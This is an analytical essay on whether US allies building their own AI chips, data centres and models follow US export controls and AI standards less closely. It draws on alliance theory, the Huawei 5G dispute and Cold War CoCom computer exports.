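# Do allies with their own AI capability follow US AI standards and export controls less closely?

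## What allies depend on, and what Washington asks of them

Many US allies are building their own AI data centres, chips and models, and it is an open question whether this makes them less willing to follow US export controls and US standards for advanced AI. On 26 November 2026, the Dutch foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" over the MATCH Act, a US bill that could end the Dutch machine maker ASML's business in China (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026).

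A state that supplies others with security or key technology is a patron, and a friendly state that relies on it is a dependent ally. The United States, the patron in AI, asks its allies above all to keep China from getting advanced chips and the machines that make them. It would also like them to share its approach to testing and securing the strongest models. How easily an ally can refuse depends partly on what it buys and from whom.

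### The layers of AI and who supplies them

Policy writers usually divide the AI supply chain into layers, which together they call the "AI stack". The bottom layer is the machines that make chips. ASML is the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make cutting-edge AI chips. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a March 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, also counts Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan among the countries that hold critical positions in the chip supply chain.

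American firms lead in designing AI chips. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip.

The chips go into data centres. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), finds that only 32 countries have data centres built specifically for AI. Most users rent computing power from a cloud operator. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a tracker from the research group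 Epoch AI. Google alone holds roughly a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

The models are at the top. American and Chinese companies have built virtually all of the top-ranked general-purpose models, known as frontier models, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, keeps up to date. Other governments that want a national model usually take an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and train it further on local data. Of the 25 national model projects that disclose their starting point, 14 use Llama, from the American company Meta. A growing minority of countries train from scratch, but two-thirds of those models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot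 AI.

An ally can therefore be strong at one layer and weak at the next, so "AI capability" is too vague a term on its own. Domestic compute means AI chips and data centres on a state's territory, whoever owns them and wherever the chips were made. Model capability means that a state's own firms or institutes can train strong models. A chokepoint is a product or service that others need and few suppliers can provide. The Netherlands has a chokepoint in ASML but no frontier model. Abu Dhabi's $3.5 billion "sovereign" government cloud consists of Nvidia chips in a system that Oracle operates.

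Measured by location, computing power is more concentrated still. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries. The often-repeated claim that the two powers hold 90% comes from Epoch's May 2025 count of chip clusters, in which the United States had about three-quarters and China 15%. The methods differ, so the lower Chinese figure is not evidence that China's share has shrunk. Smuggling also makes that share more uncertain. Epoch's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s were smuggled into China through 2025, which would be about a third of all the AI computing power there.

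### Data centres on home soil and American law

A computer's location does not determine whose law its operator must obey. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) studied who runs the data centres outside the United States. For each of 193 countries, they asked the AI search tool Perplexity whether the country had any "sovereign compute projects", and used web searches and industry databases when it gave no clear answer. They checked every entry by hand and stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024. They found 775 projects in 123 countries, some running and some only planned, with about $360 billion of investment.

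| Who operates the project | Share of projects | Share of investment value |
|---|---|---|
| US companies | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese companies | 8% | 5% |
| Companies from the host country | 10% | 11% |
| Other foreign companies | 12% | negligible |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% |

Investment value stands in for computing power here, so the right-hand column matters more. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of value rises to 56%. Excluding projects with no known operator, American companies run three-quarters of the rest, though nobody knows whether the excluded projects resemble the others. The sample is limited to public announcements and undercounts China. The search for "sovereign" projects may also favour government-backed schemes over ordinary commercial sites, and the sample ends before most of the construction now in the news.

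The operator matters because international law lets states claim authority over their own citizens and companies abroad (the nationality principle), as well as over what happens on their soil (the territorial principle). Richardson and colleagues therefore call an American operator a "jurisdictional hook". Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, a provider under US jurisdiction must hand over data in its possession, custody or control when the authorities lawfully demand it, wherever the data is stored, as Chavez (2026) explains in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*. A customer who holds the only encryption keys can limit what the provider is able to produce, but the provider still has the legal duty. Chatham House reports that concern about the act is growing even among allies, and cites a Canadian government paper of November 2025. A legal claim does not guarantee Washington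 control over a given data centre, which also depends on its power to enforce the claim, the company's cooperation and any agreement with the host government.

### The rush to build

Governments have noticed this dependence. Chavez tracked roughly 40 government-backed sovereign AI projects in about 30 countries in 2024, and nearly 130 in more than 50 countries by January 2026. Sovereign AI here means a government's effort to control some part of the chips, data centres, models or data that its country's AI relies on. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 projects in 67 countries, 41 of them new in the first half of 2026. The other 143 date from before 2026, which is more than Chavez had found by January, so a small part of the apparent growth comes from older projects that were found late.

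The totals also make the movement look stronger than it is in other ways. Forty percent of the countries in the index back only one project each. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed money, and CNAS warns that disclosed sums mix announced intentions with money already spent. Four in five of the new projects in early 2026 are for infrastructure, which in practice mostly means buying American. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of all the infrastructure projects in the index. More than three-fifths of all projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have an American one. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and the summer of 2026.

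Much of this building is hedging, which in the study of alliances means keeping a second source or partner in case the patron withdraws. Chavez argues that many governments fear Washington will change its rules, restrict access or use their dependence as leverage. In June 2026 Washington cut off foreign access to two American models, and Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes the main reaction abroad as alarm at an American "kill switch". Few analysts think hedging can make a country independent. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, conclude that almost no country can control every layer of the AI supply chain, because minerals, energy, chips, networks and talent each have concentrated suppliers. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which countries map their dependencies, diversify their suppliers and insist on systems that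 a buyer can move elsewhere. Song and colleagues add that a country gains leverage by becoming indispensable somewhere in the chain, so they favour controlling a chokepoint over building another data centre.

### How American export controls reach foreign firms

A data centre with no American owner or operator can still fall under US rules because of the chips inside it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, keeps a list of goods, software and technology that exporters need a licence to ship to certain destinations. Officials have generally presumed that they would deny licences for advanced chips bound for China, so the requirement has worked much like a ban. BIS also requires a licence to sell covered items to the companies and institutions on its Entity List, which includes the Chinese electronics company Huawei.

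These rules still apply after goods leave the United States, so a foreign owner may need American permission to resell a chip. They also cover some things that were never in the United States. Under the minimum-content ("de minimis") rule, a product from a foreign factory is subject to US controls when American parts make up more than a set share of it. The foreign direct product rule goes further and covers foreign-made goods produced with American technology or software, or with equipment that was itself produced with them. In December 2024 BIS created two new versions of that rule and changed the minimum-content rules for chipmaking machines, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. A foreign chipmaking machine now falls under the controls if it contains any American-origin chip. BIS counts chips made with American machines as American in origin,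 and CSIS concludes that this definition covers effectively every chip on earth.

In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay a $36 million US penalty for sending about $72 million worth of foreign-made sensors and automotive software to Huawei and its affiliates between 2020 and 2024 (BIS, 2026). The penalty did not require any change in German law.

BIS can also tell a single company by letter that a particular sale now needs a licence. Such letters take effect without a public rule, and an allied government may learn of one only from the company that received it.

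In November 2026 BIS extended its export controls to computing power that customers rent remotely. Since 19 November, a supplier has needed a licence for advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Most important for allies, the rule can apply to chips already in place, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a foreign data centre later takes on such a customer, its owner or operator must ask BIS for authorisation.

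The rule's legal basis is less firm than its wording suggests. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity as a service was outside its regulations, and it had supported a bill in Congress that would have given it the power to regulate such sales. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as an apparent expansion of BIS's authority that covers services provided by non-Americans.

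The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, out of concern that chips might leak from there to China. Trade records give some reason for this concern. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore get chips more easily than a Malaysian one, which makes it harder to do without American operators. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that exports to the United Arab Emirates now need licences too, except for deals among preapproved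 parties.

### What allies could do under their own laws

Washington would rather have allies impose matching controls than regulate their firms from abroad, partly because it does not control every chokepoint. Allies have long coordinated export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree on lists of sensitive goods. The group decides by consensus, Russia is a member, and adding an item can take three years. Its founding document also rules out controls aimed at any one state, so an ally that wants to act against China must use national law. CSIS compared allies' national laws with American law as of March 2025.

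| American tool | What allies had |
|---|---|
| Licence list for chips and machines | All could add items of their own; EU members do so one by one |
| Entity List | No equivalent in the EU, only sanctions; narrower lists in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
| Controls on a product's end use | Mostly for weapons of mass destruction and military uses only |
| Ban on citizens helping China make advanced chips | None under export law; South Korea and Taiwan restrict some of this work through other laws |
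| Foreign direct product rule | No meaningful equivalent |

In 2023, the Netherlands and Japan used existing legal powers to require export licences for chipmaking machines. Japan's statute dates from 1949. CSIS therefore concludes that a lack of legal powers alone cannot explain why allies lag behind Washington, and that enforcement capacity and willingness also matter. The study leaves open whether the reluctance came from clumsy American diplomacy or a lack of political will.

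The conclusion holds well for the licence list. It holds less well for the other rows, where an ally that wanted to copy Washington would often have to pass new laws first. But an ally without those laws may have chosen not to pass them. China, for example, has adopted at least five laws since 2020 to build up its own economic weapons, several of them close to the American originals.

### Standards without a statute

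Export controls are law, but American "standards" for frontier AI are harder to define because few federal rules bind the companies that build the models. The term can mean joint testing, where government institutes from several countries examine a model together or share their methods. It can also mean technical standards, documents that specify how to measure a risk or make two systems work together. These acquire force mainly when a regulator or a government buyer requires them. Or it can mean voluntary commitments by companies to test their models, secure them and report on them.

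An ally gives up little by joining all of these and breaks no law by refusing. It can also make binding what Washington leaves voluntary, in which case it follows US standards less closely by being stricter. The US requirements with real force are often conditions on hardware exports. Under the November 2026 rule, for instance, BIS expects a chip exporter to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, and to treat a refusal to supply those records as a warning sign that it must resolve before shipping. Exports of models are now less regulated because, as Holland & Knight notes, the same rule removed a control on exporting model weights (the trained parameters) that the Biden administration had introduced.

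### Signing, legislating, enforcing

Adherence to an American rule has three steps. An ally can sign up to the rule, write it into its own law, and enforce it. Signing up is the easiest step to take. It is also the easiest to observe, because governments announce signatures and publish laws but say far less about licence refusals and inspections. Pax Silica, the American-led declaration on AI supply chains, is in practice what Chavez calls a coordination pledge.

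Chinese firms stockpiled chipmaking equipment in 2023 after the Netherlands and Japan announced export controls but before they enforced them. Both governments announced their plans in March, but Japan began enforcement in July and the Netherlands in September. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan, according to customs data that CSIS cites from the *Financial Times*. Anyone who scored the two countries in April 2023 would have counted them as aligned, though neither was enforcing its controls yet.

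Even after an export control law takes effect, officials have considerable discretion. Japan's controls covered 23 types of equipment, but Reuters reported that Tokyo, unlike Washington, would not start from a presumption of denial. Two countries with similar control lists can therefore ship very different quantities.

An ally can also look compliant without having decided anything. A company may obey an American rule that its own government never adopted, because it fears a penalty like Bosch's or needs American parts, and its exports to China then fall. CSIS notes that the December 2024 rules restricted South Korean chipmaking equipment and memory chips in this way, with a possible exemption if Seoul passed equivalent controls. A South Korean law passed on those terms would count as adherence, but it would be poor evidence that Seoul agreed with the policy.

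## Why capability might loosen or tighten an ally's ties, and a test on 70 states

An ally may follow an American rule because it agrees with it, or only because it fears the consequences of refusing. An ally that obeys out of fear should obey less as it grows more capable and needs Washington less, while one that agrees with the rule has no reason to change course. New wealth or technology may even make the rule easier for it to follow. Most of these arguments come from political scientists' work on military alliances and trade, and they apply to chips and AI models with some adjustment.

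### Autonomy in exchange for protection

In 1991 the political scientist James Morrow gave a reason to expect stronger allies to be less compliant. His paper *Alliances and Asymmetry* argued that in many alliances one state provides security and the other gives up autonomy in return, whereas older theory treated alliances as a way for states to pool their military strength. Morrow's idea is now known as the autonomy-security trade-off. In his terms, security is a state's ability to preserve the arrangements it likes, and autonomy is its freedom to pursue changes it wants. Miyaoka's *A Review of the Autonomy-Security Trade-off Model* explains that the weaker state typically gets protection and gives up some autonomy, for example by hosting bases or giving the stronger state some control over its policies. An ally that adopts American export controls against its own commercial interest is giving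 up autonomy in this way.

Morrow tested the theory on 164 alliances formed between 1815 and 1965. A blog post, Monotonous Menagerie's *Literature review* (2011), reproduces the counts. Of these alliances, 16 of the 42 from the nineteenth century and 60 of the 122 from the twentieth were asymmetric, meaning that one side gained security and the other autonomy. In both centuries the asymmetric alliances lasted longer on average. *Testing alternative models of alliance duration, 1816-1984* (1997) later compared four theories on 207 alliances and found that key elements of the security-autonomy theory affected how long alliances lasted in the expected way. Neither study shows whether a weaker ally complies less as it grows, because an alliance can last a long time even if one member often disobeys the other.

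Morrow's text could support either answer. Morrow predicts that an ally whose military capabilities grow will demand more autonomy, but adds on the next page that changes in the weaker ally's capabilities will not greatly alter the exchange, because the patron supplies most of the protection whatever the ally does. Both can be true if new strength matters only when it replaces what the patron provides. A few more warships would not do that, but a nuclear arsenal might, so it is useful to compare Britain and West Germany, which made different nuclear choices.

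Japan fits the second statement better than the first. Its military spending has risen since the 1960s, apart from the 2000s, and its forces have taken on wider duties alongside American ones. Yet Miyaoka shows that the area of US bases in Japan hardly changed between the mid-1970s and the mid-2010s, while Japan's payments towards the cost of US forces generally rose. Miyaoka suggests one explanation is that the bases also protect Japan, because an attack on them would draw the United States into a war. Giving up sales to China brings an ally no such direct protection, so Japan's record on bases may be a poor guide to its behaviour on export controls. Miyaoka also cites the opposite argument about South Korea, that growing power might encourage it to take back some of the autonomy it gave up.

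*With or without you* (2025), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, argues that junior allies willingly trade some autonomy for protection but also try to reduce their dependence on the state that protects them.

### Trade and network hubs

A patron can withhold trade as well as protection. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that trade creates political power because the two sides rarely need it equally. If a small country sends a third of its exports to a large neighbour that could easily buy similar goods elsewhere, the small country has much more to lose from a quarrel. Its government may then adjust its foreign policy without receiving an explicit demand. On this theory, an ally that learns to make a product at home, or finds another seller, should become harder to pressure.

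The economists Ernest Liu and David Yang tested Hirschman's ideas on modern trade data and found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less power than the size of its economy would suggest (Harvard Gazette, *When global trade is about more than money*, 2025). *International Power* (Liu and Yang, 2025) also reports that countries respond to worsening relations by adjusting their trade to build up more power of their own. This complicates any test of whether AI capability makes allies less compliant. A quarrel with Washington could lead an ally both to invest in its own chips and to reject American rules, so the two would appear together even if the chips did not cause the refusal.

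Trade totals can also hide dependence on a single product or service. Networks of money, data and goods tend to develop hubs, a few points through which most of the traffic passes. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argue that a state with legal authority over a hub and domestic institutions with the power to act can watch what passes through (the panopticon effect) or cut others off (the chokepoint effect).

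They compare SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments, with the internet. When the United States and its allies agreed, they could monitor SWIFT and shut countries out of it. Washington could collect data from the internet even when its allies objected, but it had no institutions able to make American internet companies cut other states off. It now has what it needs to cut states off from advanced chips, because nearly every chip depends on American technology and BIS can refuse licences.

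When a state uses its control of a network hub as a weapon, other states have a reason to leave the network. Farrell and Newman expect states to stay only as long as they gain more than they lose. They point to China, which appears to have rethought its reliance on foreign chipmakers after Washington moved to cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from its suppliers. They think American power would suffer more if allies left than if rivals did, because West European allies are the most likely to control important hubs or build credible alternatives. But in 2019 those allies still gained more than they lost from American dominance. When Washington reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, some European officials began looking for ways to finance trade outside the US financial system, but Farrell and Newman expected little practical effect in the short term.

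### Why capability might strengthen the tie

These theories mostly assume that an ally's new capability is its own, but much of what allies are building in AI is not. A data centre full of Nvidia chips keeps its value only while its owner can get replacements and, in a few years, the next generation of chips. The November 2026 rule on remote access also gives Washington a say over some of the data centre's customers. An ally that builds such a data centre gives Washington something new to withhold, and the bigger the investment, the more a cut-off would hurt.

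A domestic industry can also want what Washington wants, because companies that compete with Chinese suppliers benefit when their government shuts those suppliers out. After Japan excluded Huawei from its fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks in December 2018, the telecoms company NTT bought a 5% stake in the electronics maker NEC to develop 5G technology, and the government offered a 15% tax cut for investment in 5G. Krolikowski and Hall (2023), in *Non-decision decisions in the Huawei 5G dilemma*, call the ban a boon to NEC and its rival Fujitsu. Neither company could supply the full range of equipment when the government made its decision, so their lobbying is unlikely to explain the ban, but the ban gave them an interest in keeping it. Industry can also give an ally a reason to resist export controls. Companies that sell to China, such as ASML, lose money from the controls, and the more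 such companies an ally has, the more the controls cost it.

A more basic objection is that allies may follow Washington because they and the United States fear the same country. Lee, Han and Zhu (2022), in *Decoupling from China*, compared how Australia, Japan and South Korea responded to the American campaign against Huawei. They conclude that the responses differed mainly because each government assessed the security risk for itself, not because of pressure from the Trump administration. Australia banned Huawei before the United States did, so its ban is hard to explain as following Washington's lead.

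Shared fear and dependence are difficult to separate because they tend to occur in the same places. The National Interest's *The U.S. Burden-Sharing Dilemma* notes that a threat to abandon an ally carries more weight when the ally feels threatened by someone else. A government that is afraid of China may therefore follow US rules on China because it shares the US's concern, because it depends on US protection, or both, and an outside observer sees only that it follows them.

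### A worked example

A simple calculation with hypothetical numbers makes the arguments easier to compare. Suppose that following an American rule costs an ally 3 in lost sales or higher prices. If the ally refuses, there is a 0.5 chance that Washington will punish it, which would cost it 10. Refusing then has an expected cost of 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is more than 3, so the ally complies. At the same chance of punishment, it will comply whenever the punishment would cost it more than 6.

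| Change | Cost of complying | Chance of punishment | Loss if punished | Expected cost of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | Complies |
| Home supply halves the loss | 3 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | Refuses |
| New data centre on American chips | 3 | 0.5 | 16 | 8 | Complies more firmly |
| Washington needs the ally's product and hesitates to punish | 3 | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | Refuses |
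| Ally's own exporters lose sales to China | 6 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | Refuses |
| Home supply halves the loss, but the ally fears China too | 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | Complies |

In the second and third rows, the ally has gained AI capability, and its choice depends on whether the new capability replaces American supply or adds to it. Chokepoints instead make punishment less likely. The last row shows why a government that shares Washington's fears may follow a rule even when it has little to lose by refusing.

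Real allies can also avoid giving an answer. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Kim 2025) calls this demand evasion, in which the ally leaves a repeated request unanswered without provoking punishment. Suppose the ally loses 1 by stalling and the other numbers are as in the first row. Its expected loss is smaller from stalling than from complying as long as the chance of being punished for stalling is below 0.2. With the new data centre on American chips, the chance has to be below 0.125, so greater dependence leaves less room for delay. Even so, an ally with a lot to lose may stall if it thinks Washington is not watching closely.

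The calculation assumes that the ally knows how likely punishment is, which governments rarely do, and that each dispute has no effect on later ones. But an ally that refuses once may get less protection for years. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, so the nearest evidence comes from an earlier dispute over technology.

### The Huawei test

From 2019 the United States pressed governments around the world to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks, arguing that Beijing could use the company to spy or disrupt critical infrastructure. *The US Way or Huawei?* (Christie, Jakobsen and Jakobsen, 2023) uses the dispute to test several theories of why states side with a great power. It covers 70 states from the top third of the International Monetary Fund's list of economies by size, and uses news reports to score each state's position on 15 October 2021.

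| Score | Position on Huawei's 5G equipment | States | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full use, no apparent restrictions | 18 | Hungary, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |
| 2 | Open approach, use likely in future | 23 | South Korea, Brazil, Turkey |
| 3 | Considerable restrictions, or operators choosing other suppliers | 23 | Germany, France, the Netherlands |
| 4 | Full ban | 6 | Japan, Britain, Australia |

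They then used an ordered logit, a statistical method for outcomes that can be ranked but have no fixed distance between ranks. It treats each state as having an underlying level of resistance to Huawei, and estimates the "cut points" at which rising resistance moves a state from one score to the next. They tested a state's economic size, military spending and distance from Beijing in one model, its military ties to the United States in another, and its trade with both powers in the last.

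Military ties gave the most consistent results. Christie and colleagues calculated how likely a state was to score 1 or 4 at the lowest and highest value of each measure, with the other measures held at their averages.

| Tie to the United States | Chance of full use | Chance of full ban |
|---|---|---|
| Not an ally | 40.7% | 2.1% |
| Ally | 20.4% | 6.0% |
| Fewest US troops | 44.4% | 2.2% |
| Most US troops | 5.1% | 25.3% |
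| No arms imports from the United States | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| Highest share of arms from the United States | 7.5% | 18.1% |

Alliance by itself made a modest difference, partly because Christie and colleagues defined it broadly, including "strategic partners" without a defence treaty. Troops and weapons mattered more, which supports the idea that states follow a patron when they rely on it for defence. Trade mattered much less. States that bought more from China were somewhat more open to Huawei, but trade with the United States had no detectable effect. This counts against a simple version of Hirschman's theory, at least for American trade. It does not test Farrell and Newman's argument, because a country's total trade with the United States is a poor measure of whether it depends on an American hub.

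Richer states, and states that spent more on their armed forces, were more likely to reject Huawei. This result bears most directly on capability, and it is the opposite of what we would expect if strength made allies independent of Washington. Christie and colleagues suggest that stronger states are better able to withstand retaliation from Beijing. This is plausible, and the usual argument leaves it out. An ally caught between two great powers can become less dependent on both, and its greater independence from China may look from outside like greater loyalty to the United States.

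### Problems with the scores

The finding about rich states is weaker than it looks. With only 70 states, Christie and colleagues limited the number of variables in each model and tested economic size and military ties separately. Many of the richest states are also American allies, so part of the apparent effect of wealth may come from alliance. Economic size is also a crude measure of technical capability. Saudi Arabia, for example, is rich enough to be in the sample but could not have built its own 5G equipment.

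The results table does not match the text either. A scale with four steps needs three cut points, but the table has five. Christie and colleagues also ran a six-step version as a check, which would need five, so the table may show that one. In the model of military ties, the predicted probabilities imply a gap of about 4.0 between the lowest and highest cut points, but the table gives 3.6. The table also shows an effect for imports from China that is nearly seven times its standard error, which would make it by far the strongest result in the study, yet the text describes it as only weakly significant. Christie and colleagues say that the six-step version and two other methods gave similar results. The direction of the findings is therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

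Some scores are also questionable. Poland signed a 5G security agreement with Washington and got a 4, but the Czech Republic and Slovakia signed such agreements too and got a 3. Only six states are in the top category, so changing even one score could matter. A score of 3 also covers very different behaviour. Denmark got one for passing a law to screen foreign investment, while Norway got one because its biggest telecoms company chose another supplier, although the government had imposed no restrictions. The study measures how closed a country was to Huawei, which is a looser idea than following an American rule.

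The scores also capture a single day. Christie and colleagues point out that Turkey moved closer to Huawei in March 2022 and that Canada banned the company two months later. The scores can be used to compare strong states with weak ones, but they cannot show how a state's behaviour changes as it becomes stronger, which is what matters for allies now building AI industries.

The study's largest gap for this question is that it did not record whether a state had its own supplier. Three of Huawei's main competitors were Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland and Samsung of South Korea. Sweden scored 4, Finland 3 and South Korea 2, so having a home supplier did not by itself predict a country's position. South Korea's position is the hardest to explain, because the country hosts one of the largest American garrisons abroad and Samsung stood to gain from a ban, yet the government said it would not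 interfere in private companies' decisions. Lee and colleagues attribute this muted response to South Korea's own view of the risk. The case also shows that a home supplier can reduce dependence on one foreign country but not another, since Samsung's equipment could have replaced Huawei's while South Korea still relied on American troops.

Export controls also differ from the Huawei dispute in what Washington asks of other countries. In the Huawei dispute, it asked them to buy from someone else, and Ericsson and Nokia were ready to sell. With export controls, it asks an ally to give up its own customers, which usually costs more and hurts companies with more influence at home.

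### Japan, Britain and Germany

A single score can miss a lot, as a comparison of three governments shows. Krolikowski and Hall studied Japan, Britain and Germany, which had large economies, their own intelligence agencies and important trade with China. All three relied on the United States for intelligence and security, and none had a domestic company that could fully replace Huawei at the time. Each eventually excluded Huawei or made its role much harder, but avoided making a single open decision to do so.

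Japan moved fastest, announcing on 10 December 2018 that it would consider security risks when buying equipment, without naming Huawei. The big mobile operators soon said they would not use Huawei in their 5G networks. Four days after the announcement, the ministry that allocates radio frequencies required operators to take the government's policy into account in order to receive them. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe denied that the policy targeted any company or followed an American demand. China hardly reacted, whereas it had denounced Australia for its open ban and cut imports of Australian goods. A government that wants to side with Washington may therefore have good reason to hide it, and a researcher who relied on official statements would have put Japan in the wrong category.

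Germany moved toward restricting Huawei in small steps. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government decided in February 2019 not to exclude the company, and American officials warned that they might share less intelligence with Germany. In April 2021 parliament passed a law that lets the interior ministry judge a supplier's political trustworthiness as well as the safety of its equipment. The law does not name Huawei, and Germany had still not formally banned the company when Krolikowski and Hall finished their study in 2022. German commentators told them that officials still had to build a system to enforce the law and that Huawei's equipment might stay in the networks for years.

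In early 2020 Boris Johnson's government decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of Britain's 5G network, although the Trump administration had pressed for a total ban. Washington then restricted Huawei's access to American chip technology. Britain's cyber security agency concluded that this would make the company's equipment less secure and harder to check, and in July the government banned new purchases and ordered operators to remove Huawei from 5G networks by the end of 2027. The American export control worked without Britain having to accept Washington's view of Huawei, because it made Huawei's products less reliable and so, in effect, changed what a British technical agency could approve.

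Japan and Britain both scored 4, although Japan moved before any such chip restriction and Britain only after one. Even in Britain, American pressure was only one cause. Johnson's chief of staff, Eddie Lister, privately told a Huawei lobbyist that "there's an American concern and a parliamentary concern". Members of Parliament objected to China's handling of the pandemic, its threat to impose a security law on Hong Kong and its treatment of the Uighurs. By May 2020 about 50 of them were prepared to vote against the government, enough to defeat it, so Johnson might well have had to ban Huawei even if Washington had not changed its chip rules.

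## British and French computers in the Cold War

In 2020 an American rule about chips changed what a British agency could approve. Fifty years earlier, Washington had a say over computers that Britain designed and built because they contained American parts. Britain and France both backed national computer companies in the 1960s, and both ran into American controls. Britain wanted to sell computers to the Soviet bloc, and France wanted to buy American ones for its nuclear weapons programme.

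### CoCom and its exceptions

Britain's disputes went through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which the United States and its allies set up in 1949 to agree on what they would not sell to communist countries. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Its members negotiated common lists of goods, and each government enforced them under its own law. Britain used a 1939 act passed to save shipping space and foreign currency during the war.

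*Swimming with the coelacanth* (2024), a history based on British government archives, describes the export control list that Britain published for its traders in 1966. The list ran to 15 pages of small print and covered 20 categories of munitions, 41 of atomic energy equipment and more than 240 of industrial goods. In bold type, the government also warned manufacturers not to reveal technical know-how, especially to visiting technicians and students.

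Britain had therefore agreed to the controls and written them into law, but how well it enforced them is harder to judge. Most of the recorded prosecutions were for smuggling diamonds, gold and other goods with no military use, and perhaps two in the 1940s and 1950s concerned strategic goods for the Soviet bloc or China. In one of them a London court fined a company £3,000 over parts for naval diesel engines that ended up in China. So few cases could mean that customs officers missed a lot, or that the licensing system stopped most illegal exports before anyone shipped them.

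A company that wanted to sell something on the list could ask its government to request an exception from CoCom. The government usually argued that the goods had little strategic value. Any member could block the request, and the United States often tried to. The United States also made the most requests itself, submitting 2,178 of the 4,423 made between 1971 and 1975, so British firms had some reason to suspect that the rules were easier on their American competitors.

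Washington could also stop a sale through its controls on the re-export of American goods. A European product with American parts might need American permission whatever CoCom decided. Prime Minister Edward Heath worried that American electronics in Concorde would prevent its sale to China. Washington now claims much broader authority over foreign-made goods under the foreign direct product rule.

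The British and American governments also disagreed about the purpose of the controls. American officials argued that the Soviet Union could not mass-produce reliable computers, so denying it Western ones forced it to spend heavily on making its own. British officials thought this came close to economic warfare and accepted controls only as a defensive measure. They also complained that the lists changed too slowly. By 1967 Britain's electronics trade body wanted to scrap the embargo list and suspected that American companies kept items on it until they were ready to sell in Eastern Europe themselves.

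### ICL and the Soviet orders

In 1968 nearly all of Britain's computer makers merged into International Computers Limited (ICL) with the government's support. The Soviet Union was an attractive customer because it planned to install 32,000 computers by the mid-1970s, could not build enough of them, and had nothing suitable for Gosplan, its economic planning agency. In December 1969 ICL's chairman, John Wall, told the British government to expect orders worth £50 million to £100 million from Eastern Europe over five years. He also hoped to persuade the Soviets to base their new range of commercial computers on ICL's System 4 instead of IBM's designs.

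ICL first had to get CoCom's approval for two machines, one for Gosplan and one for the Institute of Automation in Moscow. Its computers used components from American companies, including Motorola, Fairchild and Control Data. Earlier that year Britain and the United States had reached an understanding about such sales. Britain could keep exporting all but the most powerful computers, but not computer technology or know-how, and the United States would not withhold the components ICL needed. The United States also agreed to look favourably on a few machines above CoCom's limits. For these, Britain had to show that the buyer was unlikely to divert the machine to military work, that the machine suited its stated purpose, and that someone would check how the buyer used it. The two governments soon disagreed about what the understanding meant.

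Wall expected IBM to "pull every string in Washington" to delay the licences, and asked ministers to keep the deal secret from the company. Prime Minister Harold Wilson wanted "maximum pressure" on the Americans to approve them before Christmas. If they refused, a cabinet committee was to consider exporting the machines anyway. The Foreign Office told its diplomats in Washington to play on American fears that CoCom would suffer if the United States alienated its allies. Washington eventually approved the Gosplan computer, but later than Wilson had hoped. Press cuttings in the CIA's *Inquiry from Mr. George Murphy, Joint Congressional Committee on Atomic Energy* (1971) include a *Times* report from February 1970 that Britain had still not licensed four large machines for Soviet customers, including Gosplan.

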